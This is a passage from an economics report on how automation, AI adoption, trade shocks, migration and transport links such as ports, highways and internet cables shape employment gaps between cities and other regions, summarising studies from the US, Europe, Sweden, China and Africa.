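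Between 2012 and 2017, total employment grew more in regions with greater exposure. For a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure, the additional growth was 0.4% of a region's initial working-age population, both in a group of 12 European countries and in the United States. This is 400 more jobs in a region with 100,000 people of working age. In Canada the gain was 2.0%, or 2,000 jobs.

Most of the gains were in work that does not follow set rules, and in services that mainly supply other firms, such as finance, software and law. In Europe, health, education and public administration also grew, while restaurants, hotels and leisure hardly changed. Routine manual jobs declined in regions where the technologies most relevant to them were concentrated, such as those that make computers or machinery. These losses were mostly in firms with fewer than 100 employees. Germany was again the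 exception, because its overall gain was similar to the rest of Europe's but routine manual work did not decline.

These results are compatible with the American evidence on robots, since in both cases technology that could do routine manual work was associated with fewer jobs of that kind. The broader group of technologies also includes tools that make engineers, analysts and lawyers more productive, and the gains in that work outweighed the losses. Urban regions are more exposed to digital technology, so the gains probably favoured cities. These findings are some of the clearest support for the idea that automation has widened the gap between large cities and other places.

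However, the positive effect is less certain than it looks. Patents do not show how widely a technology is used, and these run to 2021, four years after the employment figures end, so the measure partly reflects which industries inventors later found promising. Exposed regions also have more graduates and more of the services that were growing anyway. Barreto and colleagues allow for earlier employment trends and the share of jobs in exposed industries, but they have no equivalent of the European robot data to separate the effect of technology from local growth.

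Barreto and colleagues also measure employment differently from Acemoglu and Restrepo, who use the share of current residents in work. They divide the change in jobs by the region's original population, so a city that attracts many immigrants can show a gain even if its employment rate does not rise. This may partly explain Canada's large figure, although the difference from other countries is too big to accept without caution.

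### AI in American regions before ChatGPT

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found a much less favourable result for AI, one part of digital technology. "AI" here means machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and the driverless vehicles that carry goods around factories. The study covers the same 722 American commuting zones as the robot study, from 2010 to 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

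For each industry, Huang averaged the shares of firms using each of these five technologies, taken from a 2021 US Census Bureau survey, and assumed that no firm had used any of them in 2010. Data processing and hosting had the highest average, at 6%. Each zone's exposure is the sum of these industry averages, weighted by each industry's share of local jobs. The instrument combines AI use by industry in the European Union with American job shares from 1990. The early date matters because places that adopted computers in the late 1990s may also have adopted AI sooner, and computers could have affected their jobs in other ways.

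The employment rate in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI fell by 1.25 percentage points relative to a zone at the 25th percentile. Annual wages fell by about 3% in the same comparison, but the evidence for this is weak, and the effect on hourly wages was not statistically significant. The employment result held when Huang ended the period in 2019 to exclude the pandemic. Exposure to AI had no clear link with changes in employment between 1980 and 2010.

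The losses were largest in manufacturing and in less skilled services such as retail, transport and restaurants. People who had finished high school but not university lost most, as did those aged 16 to 25 and those over 45, and men lost more than women. There was no clear effect on graduates, which is surprising because researchers who score occupations usually find that AI can do more of graduates' work than of other people's. Huang notes that high exposure to AI need not reduce employment if AI makes those workers more productive.

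The estimated effect seems too large for the amount of AI involved. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure is estimated to lower the employment rate by almost one percentage point, but it corresponds to only 1.3 more adopting firms per thousand. Because the measure is an average of five technologies, the number of firms using at least one of them could be up to five times higher, or 6.5 per thousand. If these additional firms were of average size, they would employ about 0.65% of workers, fewer than the number of jobs apparently lost. Adopting firms may be much larger than average, and some losses may have spread to other businesses, but the exposure measure could also reflect other changes in the industries that use AI.

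To estimate the national effect, Huang extended Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of robots. Each firm chooses whether to pay a fixed cost for AI that makes production cheaper, and only the more productive firms gain enough to adopt it. In the main version, Huang assumes that AI costs 27% less than people for the tasks it can do. One more adopting firm per thousand then raises the national employment rate by 0.14 percentage points and wages by 0.99%, even though it lowers a zone's employment rate by about 0.75 points relative to other zones. The top row of the table illustrates the same combination of a national gain and a relative local loss.

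The national gain depends heavily on the assumed saving. If AI is only slightly cheaper than people, firms replace workers but prices hardly fall, so there is little new demand to create other jobs. For savings of up to 30%, Huang's results range from a loss of 0.20 points to a gain of 0.15. The assumed saving of 27% comes from experiments with generative AI in writing and customer service, while the data cover older systems. In the main version, national output also rises by more than 5% for each additional adopting firm per thousand, which is hardly credible. The model is therefore more useful for showing that local and national effects can have opposite signs than for estimating either effect.

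It is unclear whether digital technology added or removed jobs in exposed American regions in the 2010s. Huang disagrees with Barreto and colleagues, and their different measures of employment do not fully explain why, because Huang also found a loss in the number of jobs after allowing for changes in population. The two studies also cover different technologies and slightly different years, and one uses a survey of firms while the other uses patents.

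San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Boston were among the zones most exposed to AI. Huang allows for each zone's population, education and industrial mix, so the estimates in effect compare San Francisco with zones that are similar in these respects. They suggest that San Francisco would have had a higher employment rate with less AI. They do not show that it fell behind rural Nebraska, or that large coastal cities lost most, which would reverse the usual pattern.

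## Why large cities re-employ more people and why migration does not close the gap

When German factories installed robots, many of their workers changed tasks and stayed with the same firm. Workers without that option must find another employer, and their chances depend on who else is hiring nearby. It is only partly true that large cities offer better chances and that people elsewhere can get them by moving.

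Long-term unemployment, the share of the labour force out of work for a year or more, is the nearest thing to an international measure of re-employment. Königs and colleagues compared the regions within each OECD country that have had the highest and lowest output per worker for most of the past 15 years. Long-term unemployment is nearly twice as high in the least productive fifth of regions as in the most productive fifth, and the employment rate is 4.5 percentage points lower.

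The most productive regions usually include the capital, but a large population does not guarantee a strong labour market. The capital regions of Austria, Denmark and Norway have high unemployment. Some remote regions in the Nordic countries and New Zealand have low unemployment, mainly because few people live there to fill the jobs.

### More employers within reach

Agglomeration refers to the gains in productivity and in matching workers to jobs that come from having many firms and workers close together. The invented town of 10,000 workers and city of a million illustrate the matching gains. If 2% of jobs are vacant in each, the town has 200 vacancies and the city has 20,000. If a factory with 500 workers then closes, there are 2.5 laid-off workers for every vacancy in the town, compared with 40 vacancies for every laid-off worker in the city.

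In ordinary times this advantage disappears, because the city also has a hundred times as many people looking for work. But the city still has a greater variety of vacancies, so a toolmaker is more likely to find one that uses their skills. Searching for work is also harder the further away the job is, and most jobseekers look close to home.

In *Reducing automation risk through career mobility*, Czaller, Eriksson and Lengyel followed a random tenth of the Swedish workforce from 2005 to 2013. They assigned each occupation Frey and Osborne's probability of automation and recorded when workers moved to an occupation with a lower probability. In the metropolitan areas of Stockholm, Göteborg and Malmö, the odds of making such a move by changing employer were 35% higher than in small regions, and the odds of making one within the same firm were 20% higher.

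These estimates account for the number of firms per thousand residents, so the density of firms does not fully explain metropolitan workers' gains. When Czaller and colleagues counted only large falls in automation risk, of at least ten percentage points, changing employer no longer had a clear lead over promotion or transfer within the firm. Because the study covers people in work, many of whom changed jobs by choice, it is better evidence that cities help people leave vulnerable occupations than that cities get laid-off workers back into jobs faster.

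### New work and a wider range of industries

In Sweden, factory occupations declined at a similar pace in metropolitan areas, other large towns and small regions. As factory jobs disappeared, jobs that require a degree grew in the larger places but not in the smallest regions. The metropolitan areas had about half of Sweden's employees, but the largest cities accounted for 58% of the jobs created between 2005 and 2013, and for 65% of those in occupations with a low risk of automation.

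Some of the work that grows in cities is entirely new. Jeffrey Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2011) compared successive versions of the US census list of occupations to find new job titles, then used the 2000 census to see where people did this work. These jobs were more common in metropolitan areas that had many graduates and a wide range of industries in 1990. After Lin adjusted for workers' individual traits, the share of graduates accounted for about half of the remaining differences between metropolitan areas, and the range of industries for about a fifth.

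A new kind of specialist needs enough customers to stay busy. A hospital, a bank and a chain of shops in the same city might each need a data-security specialist for a few days a month, and together they can support a full-time job. A town with one hospital and a cannery probably has to buy the service from a firm in the city. Large cities also have a wide range of industries, so some are usually hiring while others shrink. Factory towns lacked that range when they lost their telephone operators.

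New urban work does not necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. David Autor (2019), in *Work of the Past, Work of the Future*, found that new technical jobs and new personal services for wealthy customers were mostly in dense American cities. He also found that, around 1980, people without degrees earned considerably more in dense places than elsewhere, often in middle-wage office and factory jobs. By the mid-2010s, many of those jobs had gone, more of these workers were in low-paid services, and most of their urban wage advantage had disappeared.

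### How tradable firms support local services

Tradable goods and services are those that a region can sell outside its borders, such as cars, software or insurance. A software firm with customers across the country brings in money that its staff spend locally on haircuts, meals and building work. The local multiplier is the number of local service jobs that each job in a tradable industry supports.

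*Local Multipliers* (Moretti, 2010) estimates from American census data for 1980 to 2000 that each additional manufacturing job in a city led to about 1.6 jobs in local services. A skilled job in a tradable industry led to about 2.5, and an unskilled one to about 1, because skilled workers earn more and so have more to spend in the city.

Later estimates are mostly lower. *Local multipliers and human capital in the United States and Sweden* (Moretti and Per Thulin, 2013) found that a tradable job in Sweden supported only about half a service job. *Local Job Multipliers in the United States* (Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland, 2019) also put the typical American figure below one. A low figure is plausible because new shops and restaurants hire some of their staff from other local employers, and growth pushes up wages and rents, which discourages other firms from expanding.

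The multiplier also applies to job losses. If machines replace 100 factory workers in a town and their spending disappears, the town loses another 160 jobs with Moretti's original multiplier, or 50 with a multiplier of a half. If the same technology adds skilled tradable jobs in a city, local services there grow. The multiplier therefore widens any gap that automation opens between the two places, but by less than a third as much under the lower estimates.

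### Do cities improve careers or attract people with good ones?

Cities might look better only because skilled and ambitious people choose to live in them, in which case a machine operator would gain nothing by moving to Stockholm. Researchers test this by comparing the same people before and after they move, so that lasting traits such as ability are the same on both sides of the comparison.

In an earlier version of the Swedish study, Czaller, Eriksson and Lengyel (2020), in *Automation risk along individual careers*, made this comparison step by step:

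- The average automation probability was 6.8 percentage points lower for workers in the three metropolitan areas than for those in small regions.
- Among workers of the same sex, age, education and country of birth, with or without children, the gap was about 3 points.
- When the same person worked in both kinds of place, it was only 0.3 points.

Most of the original gap therefore reflects who works in the cities. But the 0.3 points may understate the city's own contribution. Someone who learns new skills in Stockholm and then moves to a small town keeps those skills, and the comparison attributes the resulting low-risk job to the small town.

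Czaller and colleagues also looked at how each worker's risk changed from year to year. For workers without degrees, risk dropped once when they moved to a metropolitan area, and staying there brought no further gain. Graduates' risk did not clearly drop on arrival, but it then fell faster for each year they worked there. They suggested that low-skilled workers benefit from the mix of jobs on offer, such as care work, while graduates also benefit from what they learn and whom they meet.

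The published version weakens this contrast. It leaves out the years in which people moved between types of region, so any remaining gain must come from working in the city. The odds of changing to a lower-risk occupation were higher in metropolitan areas than in small regions, by 41.5% for graduates and 18.3% for non-graduates. If five in a hundred people in a small region made such a change each year, about seven in a hundred graduates and six in a hundred non-graduates would do so in a metropolitan area. Non-graduates therefore kept gaining after they arrived, though by less than graduates.

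The gain was larger for men (37%) than for women (24%), and immigrants gained little wherever they worked. Czaller and colleagues suggest that employers may not recognise immigrants' foreign qualifications and may discriminate against them.

Following the same people does not remove every bias. The comparison relies on the 12% of workers who moved between types of region, and they were younger and more often graduates than those who stayed. People also tend to move when they expect to do well, so someone who never wanted to leave home might gain less from moving. A job with a low probability of automation may still pay poorly, as care work often does.

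Research on earnings suggests that cities and other strong labour markets themselves have a larger effect. According to Königs and colleagues, a study that followed American workers as they moved found that only about half of the regional differences in earnings arose because skilled people tend to live in high-paying places. A similar study in France found that this sorting played a smaller part in regional differences in how often people lost their jobs.

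Strong labour markets may matter most to people who struggle to find any job. In the Slovak Republic, graduates' employment rate is only 1.7 percentage points higher than other people's in high-employment regions, but nearly 20 points higher in low-employment regions. The figures do not track individuals over time, so part of this difference could come from differences in who lives in each region. Still, they suggest that less educated people can gain more than graduates from living where jobs are plentiful, even if graduates there advance faster.

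### Which cities recovered from industrial decline

*Resilient, bouncing back or trapped?*, an OECD working paper, examines 449 urban labour markets in Finland, France, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States between 1975 and 2023. Its index of pressure on local industry adds up the workers leaving declining industries and gives extra weight to losses concentrated in a few industries. The index covers industrial decline from any cause, including automation, imports and mine closures.

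Barreto and colleagues report that more than half of the places withstood this pressure or recovered within a decade. Three-quarters had a fall in employment or productivity, which means that many of the places that recovered had first suffered a serious loss. Places did better if they had more universities and colleges, a broader range of services and a younger population.

All 449 places are urban, so the results show how much cities differ from one another but cannot show that cities recover better than rural areas. They also do not prove that universities caused the recoveries, because students and young workers prefer places that are already doing well.

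*The World's Rust Belts* (Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, 2023) estimates the effect of graduates on a city's employment growth by using the city's driving distance to historical colleges and universities. A college founded long before the factories closed can raise the local share of graduates, but its founders could not have chosen the site based on how the city later coped with the closures. Across 1,993 cities in six countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of graduates raised employment growth by 9.1 percentage points per decade. If a city's employment would otherwise have grown by 3% in ten years, it would grow by about 12%.

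Part of the effect came from services that employ many skilled people, which added more jobs than manufacturing lost. The method assumes that old college towns had no other lasting advantage, such as a hospital or a regional government, which may not be true everywhere. Still, the result supports the view that education matters more than size. A small university town may be more able to replace factory jobs than a large city with few graduates.

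### Why people stay where jobs are scarce

People elsewhere could in principle move to the cities with the strongest labour markets, but few do. Regions with persistently low employment lose a net 0.25% of their population a year to other parts of the country. The rate is higher in the Slovak Republic, Korea and Estonia, and very low in Japan, Germany and Spain.

At this rate, a region with 100,000 working-age people, 65,000 of them employed, would lose about 2,500 people in ten years. Even if all 2,500 had been out of work, the employment rate would rise by only 1.7 points, from 65% to 66.7%. The average gap between the top and bottom fifths of regions is 11.4 points.

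Housing costs are one of the main obstacles to moving, and they deter low-paid workers most. The worker in the earlier example would be €100 a month worse off in the capital. A graduate who could earn €1,000 more there would be €600 better off after paying the same €400 in extra rent.

Automation may also make it harder for homeowners to move by lowering the value of their homes. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2021), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered house prices in American commuting zones by about 3.5% relative to other zones between 2000 and 2015, but find no effect on rents. An owner who sold in an exposed zone would therefore have less money for a home elsewhere, though tenants would not get cheaper rent by staying.

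Some welfare benefits depend on where a person lives, and tenants in social housing may be unable to transfer to another region. Governments can do less about family ties. A parent who relies on a grandmother for childcare would have to pay for it after moving, and someone who cares for an elderly relative may be unable to leave. Staying can be the right choice for such people even if they would earn more elsewhere.

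Workers may not benefit from moving if their skills don't match the jobs available. *The role of skills and geography for job-to-job mobility* (Basauri, Kleine-Rueschkamp and colleagues, 2026) lists skill gaps and distance from vacancies as possible barriers to changing jobs. In the Swedish records, the most common changes of occupation in every type of region were between similar jobs, such as nurse and midwife or cashier and sales assistant. A machine operator who moves to Stockholm will find many vacancies, but a large share will be for programmers, teachers and others with qualifications the operator lacks.

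Regions with weak labour markets also tend to lie next to one another, as in southern Italy and south-eastern Türkiye, so residents cannot easily commute to a better labour market in the next region. They often have to move far away to reach one, which makes it harder to keep up family ties or look for work before moving.

The people who leave low-employment regions are often those who least need to. Königs and colleagues studied these moves using population records from Belgium for 2018 to 2019 and from Estonia for 2023 to 2024. People aged 45 to 54 were almost 70% less likely to leave than those aged 25 to 34. People without higher education were less likely to leave than graduates, by about 6% in Belgium and 20% in Estonia. Unemployed Belgians were 11.5% less likely to leave than Belgians with jobs, but in Estonia the two groups were equally likely to leave.

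Migration can therefore widen the gap. If 50 employed people leave a town where 700 of 1,000 adults have jobs, and nobody fills their jobs, the employment rate falls from 70% to about 68%. The town also loses some of the young and educated residents who seem to help places recover.

### Who moved when factories lost jobs to imports

The earlier evidence on import competition also shows how many workers moved. Barreto and colleagues split the decline in factory jobs in exposed regions by what happened to the workers, such as moving to another region, changing industry or stopping work. The figures are net, so workers who came to a region's factories from elsewhere offset those who left.

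| Part of the decline in factory jobs due to | Western Europe, 2002 to 2018 | United States, 2000 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between regions | 13% | 15% |
| Moves to other industries in the same region | 12% | 14% |

Most of the remaining decline came from people entering and leaving work. In the United States, 65% of the fall in factory jobs between 2000 and 2019 came from older workers reaching retirement age and fewer young people starting in factories. In Western Europe, Germany and Canada, it was also important that people moved in and out of work during their working lives.

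The American figure of 15% reflects fewer workers arriving in the exposed areas, rather than more leaving to find jobs elsewhere. Autor and colleagues found that both arrivals and departures were still unusually low in 2019, almost two decades after the surge in imports began. Many former factory workers stayed in the same communities as they grew older. According to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, a summary of the research, the later growth in employment was mostly among Hispanic workers and other smaller groups. Employment among American-born white and Black people in these areas mostly declined until the late 2010s.

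Moves between regions mattered even less for digital technology. The workers that exposed regions added between 2012 and 2017 were overwhelmingly people who had not been working before, especially those coming out of education. Migration therefore did little to spread the gains in the short term. Five years may be too short for many people to move, whereas the trade figures cover 16 to 18 years.

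### Why robots slowed population growth and imports did not

Robots seem to have had a stronger effect on migration than Chinese imports did. Faber and colleagues compared the two in American commuting zones between 1990 and 2015. The comparison is possible because robots spread most in the Midwest, while Chinese imports did the most damage in the Southeast and Northeast.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the growth of a zone's working-age population by 0.78 percentage points per decade, compared with average growth of 9.3%. Chinese imports had no clear effect. Accounting for each zone's population growth between 1970 and 1990 halved a simpler first estimate of the robots' effect.

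Tax records for 2000 to 2015 show that robots reduced arrivals without increasing departures. Faber and colleagues calculate that each robot kept away about four people of working age. The fall in arrivals, at 0.28 points per decade, is about a third of the fall in population growth. Lower arrivals may therefore not fully explain the slower population growth, although the two estimates need not match because they cover different years and come from different records.

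Imports had no such effect, which is surprising because they reduced factory employment more than robots did. For each standard deviation of exposure, factory employment fell by 5.4% per decade with imports and 1.4% with robots. The difference lay outside the factories, where robots also reduced employment in shops, business services and professional services but imports did not. In zones that specialised in services, import competition even led to more service jobs and more people moving in.

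Losses in professional services matter for migration because skilled people are the most willing to move. Robots reduced the employment of skilled and less skilled people by similar amounts, but affected skilled people's migration more than twice as strongly. Population growth slowed only in zones whose neighbours had many skilled residents, who were the most likely to have moved in. For example, an accountant in a nearby city who might have taken a job in a factory town went elsewhere or stayed at home.

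Faber and colleagues use a model to explain why robots and imports affected services so differently. As in Huang's model of AI, small savings create little new demand, while firms that save a lot expand and buy more from local accountants, hauliers and cleaners. Plausible differences between the savings from robots and from imports are enough to explain the whole contrast. Modest improvements in technology may therefore harm a town more than large ones.

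The evidence on migration is less settled than the evidence on jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked for an effect of robots on population, but their estimates were imprecise and changed with the method. Another team found that Chinese imports affected local population, which Faber and colleagues attribute to weaker controls for other changes in the same places. Faber and colleagues found no fall in arrivals after import competition, whereas Autor and colleagues did. Both teams agree that the shocks they studied did not drive large numbers of people out.

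Fewer people moved to the zones exposed to robots, but the people already living there still faced lower employment rates and wages for years. Most of those who stayed away were skilled and would rarely have competed with a laid-off welder for work, but they would have spent money in local shops and paid local taxes.

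## How ports, roads and internet links favour coasts over interiors

Few workers left the American areas that lost factory jobs to robots or imports, so any recovery in their employment had to come from employers in those areas. Automation can help employment recover if it lowers a factory's prices and sales rise enough. How much sales rise depends on how many customers the factory can reach and at what cost. Factories in regions with ports, good roads and fast internet can reach more customers at lower cost, although a new road can also bring in competitors that distance used to keep out.

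### When lower costs save jobs

Suppose machines take over a share d of the tasks that workers do in a region's factories. If output stayed the same, employment would fall by d. But the machines are cheaper and save a fraction c of what the workers cost for those tasks. If labour makes up a share s of the factories' total costs, the cost of each product falls by s × c × d. Assume that the factories pass the whole saving on to customers and that wages do not change. Sales then rise by e × s × c × d, where e is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. Adding the two changes gives the effect on employment:

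Change in employment ≈ −d + e × s × c × d

The first term is the displacement effect. The second is the part of the productivity effect that comes from the factories' own sales, so it excludes what customers buy elsewhere with the money they save.

In an example with invented values, d is 10%, s is 0.6 and c is 0.3, so prices fall by 1.8%. If e is 1, sales rise by 1.8% and employment falls by 8.2%. If e is 4, sales rise by 7.2% and employment falls by 2.8%. Employment rises only if e is above about 5.6, which is 1 divided by s × c. Adding the two effects is an approximation that works best for small changes. Multiplying them instead gives falls of 8.4% and 3.5%.

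The threshold depends on how much the machines save but not on how many tasks they take over. If they saved half the cost of labour in those tasks, employment would rise for any e above 3.3. This is why small savings did more harm than large ones in the models of robots and AI described earlier.

A region that sells mainly to its own residents has a low e. If all the bakeries in a remote town cut their prices, people there will buy only a little more bread. A region that exports furniture has a higher e because it supplies a small part of the world's furniture and can win customers from producers elsewhere by cutting its prices.

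The advantage shrinks if those other producers automate too. In the table, an exporting region has an e of 4 when only its own price changes. Worldwide sales of the product are assumed to rise by 1% for each 1% fall in the average price.

| Who installs the machines | Change in the region's sales | Change in its employment |
|---|---|---|
| Only this region | +7.2% | −2.8% |
| This region and all its competitors | +1.8% | −8.2% |
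| Only its competitors | −5.4% | −5.4% |

If everyone automates, the exporting region loses as many jobs as a region with an e of 1. If only its competitors automate, it loses orders, as can happen to exporters in developing economies when factories abroad buy robots. A high e therefore protects jobs mainly in regions that automate before their competitors.

### Measuring access to markets

A region's market access depends on how large other markets are and how easily it can reach them. One simple measure divides the output of each other place by the travel time to it, then adds up the results. *Does Investment in National Highways Help or Hurt Hinterland City Growth?* (Baum-Snow, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) used a measure of this kind to check its results for China, assuming speeds of 25 km/h on local roads and 90 km/h on expressways.

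At those speeds, a town 250 km from a large city is ten hours away by local road and less than three by expressway. Suppose the city's output is 100 and the town's only other market, two hours away, has an output of 10. The expressway nearly triples the town's market access, from 15 (100/10 + 10/2) to 41, without any change in the town itself.

This measure treats every customer as equally easy to win, but customers are worth less to a producer if they can already buy cheaply from many others. Ugolini and Verma (2025), in *An Econometric Framework for General Equilibrium Analysis of Trade Shocks*, therefore give less weight to a market that competing producers can also reach easily. By this standard, the expressway helps the town's firms by bringing them closer to customers in the city, but hurts them by giving the city's firms a cheaper route to customers in the town.

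### Why export industries gather near ports

*Internal Geography, International Trade, and Regional Specialization* (Coşar and Fajgelbaum, 2016) adds distance within a country to standard trade theory, which treats the whole country as a single point that exports what it can make relatively cheaply and imports the rest. In the model, places near a port specialise in export industries, while places beyond a certain distance do not trade with the rest of the world.

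The boundary exists because the cost of reaching the port eventually uses up the profit from exporting. Suppose a shirt sells for $10 at the port, costs $8 to make anywhere in the country and costs $1 to move 400 km by lorry. Exporting is profitable only within 800 km of the port. If machines cut the cost of making a shirt to $7.50, the limit rises to 1,000 km. If a new road halves the cost of transport instead, the limit rises to 1,600 km. In practice, higher wages and rents near the port would offset some of the advantage of being there.

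The model describes trade and does not include automation. But if e is higher for firms that sell to world markets, the same machine should eliminate fewer jobs on the port side of the boundary than in the interior. Some remote regions are exceptions because they export crops or minerals in bulk.

Coşar and Fajgelbaum found that export-oriented industries in China were more concentrated near the ports, as the model predicted. They used industry data for prefectures, which are administrative areas that usually contain a city and the surrounding counties. The pattern does not show how much of the concentration is due to transport costs, because China also opened its coast to foreign investors before its interior, which would have drawn exporters to the same places.

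Baum-Snow and colleagues provide stronger evidence that access to ports itself matters. They measured the travel time to a major international port from each of 285 prefectures, home to almost 90% of China's population. To avoid counting roads that planners had built because a place was already growing, they predicted each prefecture's access from the road network of 1962, when China had a planned economy and moved few goods between prefectures by road.

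Prefectures with better access to ports had larger populations and higher output in 2010, and higher private-sector wages in 2007. The gains were probably larger in outlying prefectures than in the main city of each region. An inland area with a fast route to a port can therefore share some of the coast's advantage. These findings support the assumption that firms with cheaper access to the world market can sell more, though they don't measure automation.

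### Fast internet in twelve African countries

Some services need an internet connection more than a port. Until the late 2000s, much of Africa relied on slow, expensive satellite links. Companies then laid submarine cables along the coasts and connected them to existing inland cables. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) uses the timing of the cables' arrival to estimate the effect of fast internet on jobs.

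A submarine cable speeds up the internet mainly in places that the land network already reaches. Hjort and Poulsen therefore compared changes in employment in connected and unconnected places as the cables arrived. If the employment rate rose from 60% to 65% in connected places and from 58% to 60% elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect would be three percentage points. This method removes the effect of permanent differences between the two groups, such as the land network's tendency to link larger towns. The estimate would still be misleading if connected towns had been about to grow faster for some other reason.

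Hjort and Poulsen found large increases in employment rates in three datasets that together cover 12 countries. Most of the increase was in more skilled occupations. Employment also rose among less educated people, though a smaller share of their gains came from those occupations. Average incomes rose too. In countries with suitable firm data, more businesses started up, and productivity and exports increased.

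Researchers found little or no sign that connected places had taken jobs from unconnected ones. The unconnected places fell behind because they missed the gains. The effect on the gap between coast and interior is less clear, because the cables land on the coast, but an inland town on the land network can benefit while a coastal village away from it does not. The divide is therefore between connected and unconnected places, and a country can change which places are connected by extending the network.

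The study does not isolate the effect of automation either, because firms use the internet to find customers and suppliers as well as to run software. It shows that a technology that favours skilled work can also raise employment among less educated people, at least where few firms previously had a good internet connection.

### Highways that slowed industry in small counties

New roads have had less favourable effects on small places. China built the first 35,000 km of its National Trunk Highway System between 1992 and 2007, at a cost of $120 billion according to The Economist's *Bridges to somewhere* (2014). Planners designed the system to link provincial capitals and cities with more than 500,000 urban residents, but the routes also passed through many small counties in between. Benjamin Faber (2013), in *Trade integration, market size and industrialization*, examined what happened to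 those counties. (He is not the Faber who studied robots and migration.)

Planners may have diverted roads to counties they expected to grow or wanted to help. Benjamin Faber therefore calculated the cheapest network that could have connected all the target cities and used it to predict which counties would get a highway. A county on the cheapest route between two large cities is likely to get a road whatever its own prospects.

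China's highways slowed GDP growth in the small counties they passed through, mainly because industrial output grew more slowly. The Economist puts the reduction in GDP growth at about 18% over time, relative to counties without a highway. These counties could still grow, since China's economy as a whole grew sevenfold between 1992 and 2011, but many people had expected the highways to help them catch up.

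The published version, *Trade Integration, Market Size and Industrialization* (2014), presents evidence that the damage came through trade, as transport between small counties and large cities became cheaper. For example, a small brewery in a remote county can survive with high costs if beer from the city is expensive to deliver. Once a highway opens, the city's brewery can undercut it. The small brewery can also sell in the city, but that helps little if its beer costs more to make.

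Automation can make this worse. If the city's brewery installs machines and the small county brewery does not, the gap between their costs grows, and the highway lets the city brewery sell its cheaper beer in the county. County residents benefit from the lower prices, but local industrial output does not measure that benefit.

Baum-Snow and colleagues found a similar division between large and small places. They call the most populous prefecture within about a day's drive a regional primate, and the others its hinterland. Having 10% more road within 450 km went with a 1.7% smaller population in hinterland prefectures and a 1.1% larger population in primates. Hinterland prefectures also came to specialise more in farming, while manufacturing and services became more concentrated in the primates.

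A place's rank within its region mattered more to its gains from better roads than its size relative to the whole country. Baum-Snow and colleagues found no similar advantage for provincial capitals or highway junctions after accounting for this rank. A medium-sized inland city can therefore gain from better roads if it is the largest for hundreds of kilometres around, which weakens the idea that roads simply favour the coast over the interior.

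Some of the people who left the hinterland were probably better off. China began to relax its restrictions on migration in the late 1990s, though migrants still had limited access to housing, schools and health care in many cities. People who stayed in the hinterland could buy cheaper goods but had fewer factories to work in. Baum-Snow and colleagues accept that migration may have raised overall welfare even as the hinterland shrank.

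### Where new links helped

Other studies of China have found that small places gained from new transport links. The strongest result comes from the railway between Qinghai and Tibet, which crosses one of China's poorest regions. According to The Economist, Yang Wang and Binzhen Wu of Tsinghua University estimated that GDP per person rose by 33% in counties that got the railway, compared with those that did not. Engineers chose the route for technical reasons, so it depended little on the local economy. The railway helped mainly by letting local manufacturers sell to the rest of the country.

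A gain of that size from transport alone is surprising. The estimate could include the effects of other public spending that came with the railway. It is also possible that a very isolated region has few factories to lose to competitors and much to gain from its first good link. The counties Benjamin Faber studied were often much closer to large cities and may have had more industry that relied on distance to protect it from competitors.

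In *Highways and Development in the Peripheral Regions of China*, Xu and Nakajima (2013) studied county-level cities, which are small cities with surrounding rural land, from 1998 to 2007. They also found that industrial output and investment rose in those that got a highway, except in those more than 300 km from a large city. Firms near a large city can supply its factories or take over work that no longer fits there, but more distant firms may be too far away to do either, even with a highway.

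The two highway studies disagree partly because Xu and Nakajima studied county-level cities, which are more urban than many of the counties in Benjamin Faber's study. The studies also use different methods. Xu and Nakajima matched cities that got a highway with similar ones that did not, which works only if their data include everything that influenced the planners. If officials gave highways to cities they privately expected to grow, the estimated gains would be too large. Faber's method is less vulnerable to this problem.

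Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Nancy Qian found in 2012 that the average Chinese county benefited from being near a highway or railway, which conflicts with Benjamin Faber's result. Baum-Snow and colleagues offer a similar explanation here, attributing the difference to the larger share of rural places in Faber's sample. This may not fully explain the difference, because they also found that better access to domestic markets lowered population and wages in the average prefecture.

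Highways have also had mixed effects in richer countries. Doerr and Gaebler (2022), in *Does Highway Access Influence Local Employment?*, studied a highway near Germany's Baltic coast that opened in stages. Employment fell by 9% in outlying municipalities within a 10 km drive of the highway, because fewer people commuted between places within the periphery. Some of these people may have driven to jobs in a city instead, in which case the municipalities lost jobs without those residents losing work.

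Frye (2022), in *Transportation Networks and the Geographic Concentration of Employment*, found that jobs and workplaces grew faster in US counties that got an interstate highway than in counties without a direct connection. Some of that difference may have come from businesses moving to be near the highway. Comparing the two groups would then count each relocated job twice, as a gain for the connected county and a loss for the unconnected one.

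The effect of a transport link also depends on which regions it connects. In *Regional inequality and growth*, Magalhães and Domingues simulated cheaper transport between Brazil's 27 states (including the federal district) with a model of 36 industries. Cheaper trade between the most developed states raised national growth and made Brazil more competitive abroad, but it could also widen regional inequality. They summarise an earlier simulation by Eduardo Haddad and Geoffrey Hewings that pointed to a similar conflict. Of the 30 links that most improved efficiency, 28 were in a group of eastern states that includes São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, while many of the links that most improved national welfare led to the poorer Northeast.

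The results of simulations like these depend on their assumptions, so they are weaker evidence than studies of existing roads. They can still help a government decide where to build, because the road that adds most to national output may not be the one that helps the poorest regions.

### How a shock in one region reaches others

Trade also spreads the effects of machines and imports to regions not directly exposed to them. Ugolini and Verma studied two ways this happens, using the rise in American imports from China between 2000 and 2007. They estimated the cost of moving goods by road, rail, water and air between 722 commuting zones, and calculated market access for 22 sectors in each zone.

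One connection is between suppliers and their customers. If imports force an American maker of car parts to contract, car factories elsewhere in the country may face shortages or higher prices, because imported parts do not fully replace the lost ones. The other is between competitors. If a furniture factory contracts and imports do not replace all its output, furniture makers in other zones gain some of its customers.

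Ugolini and Verma found that the gains from weaker competition outweighed the losses through suppliers. In a conventional regional comparison, an increase in imports of about $430 per worker lowered manufacturing employment by 0.33 percentage points of the working-age population. Allowing for these connections cut the estimated fall by about 60%, to 0.13 points. When they included services, which also buy from manufacturers, employment fell by 0.16 points.

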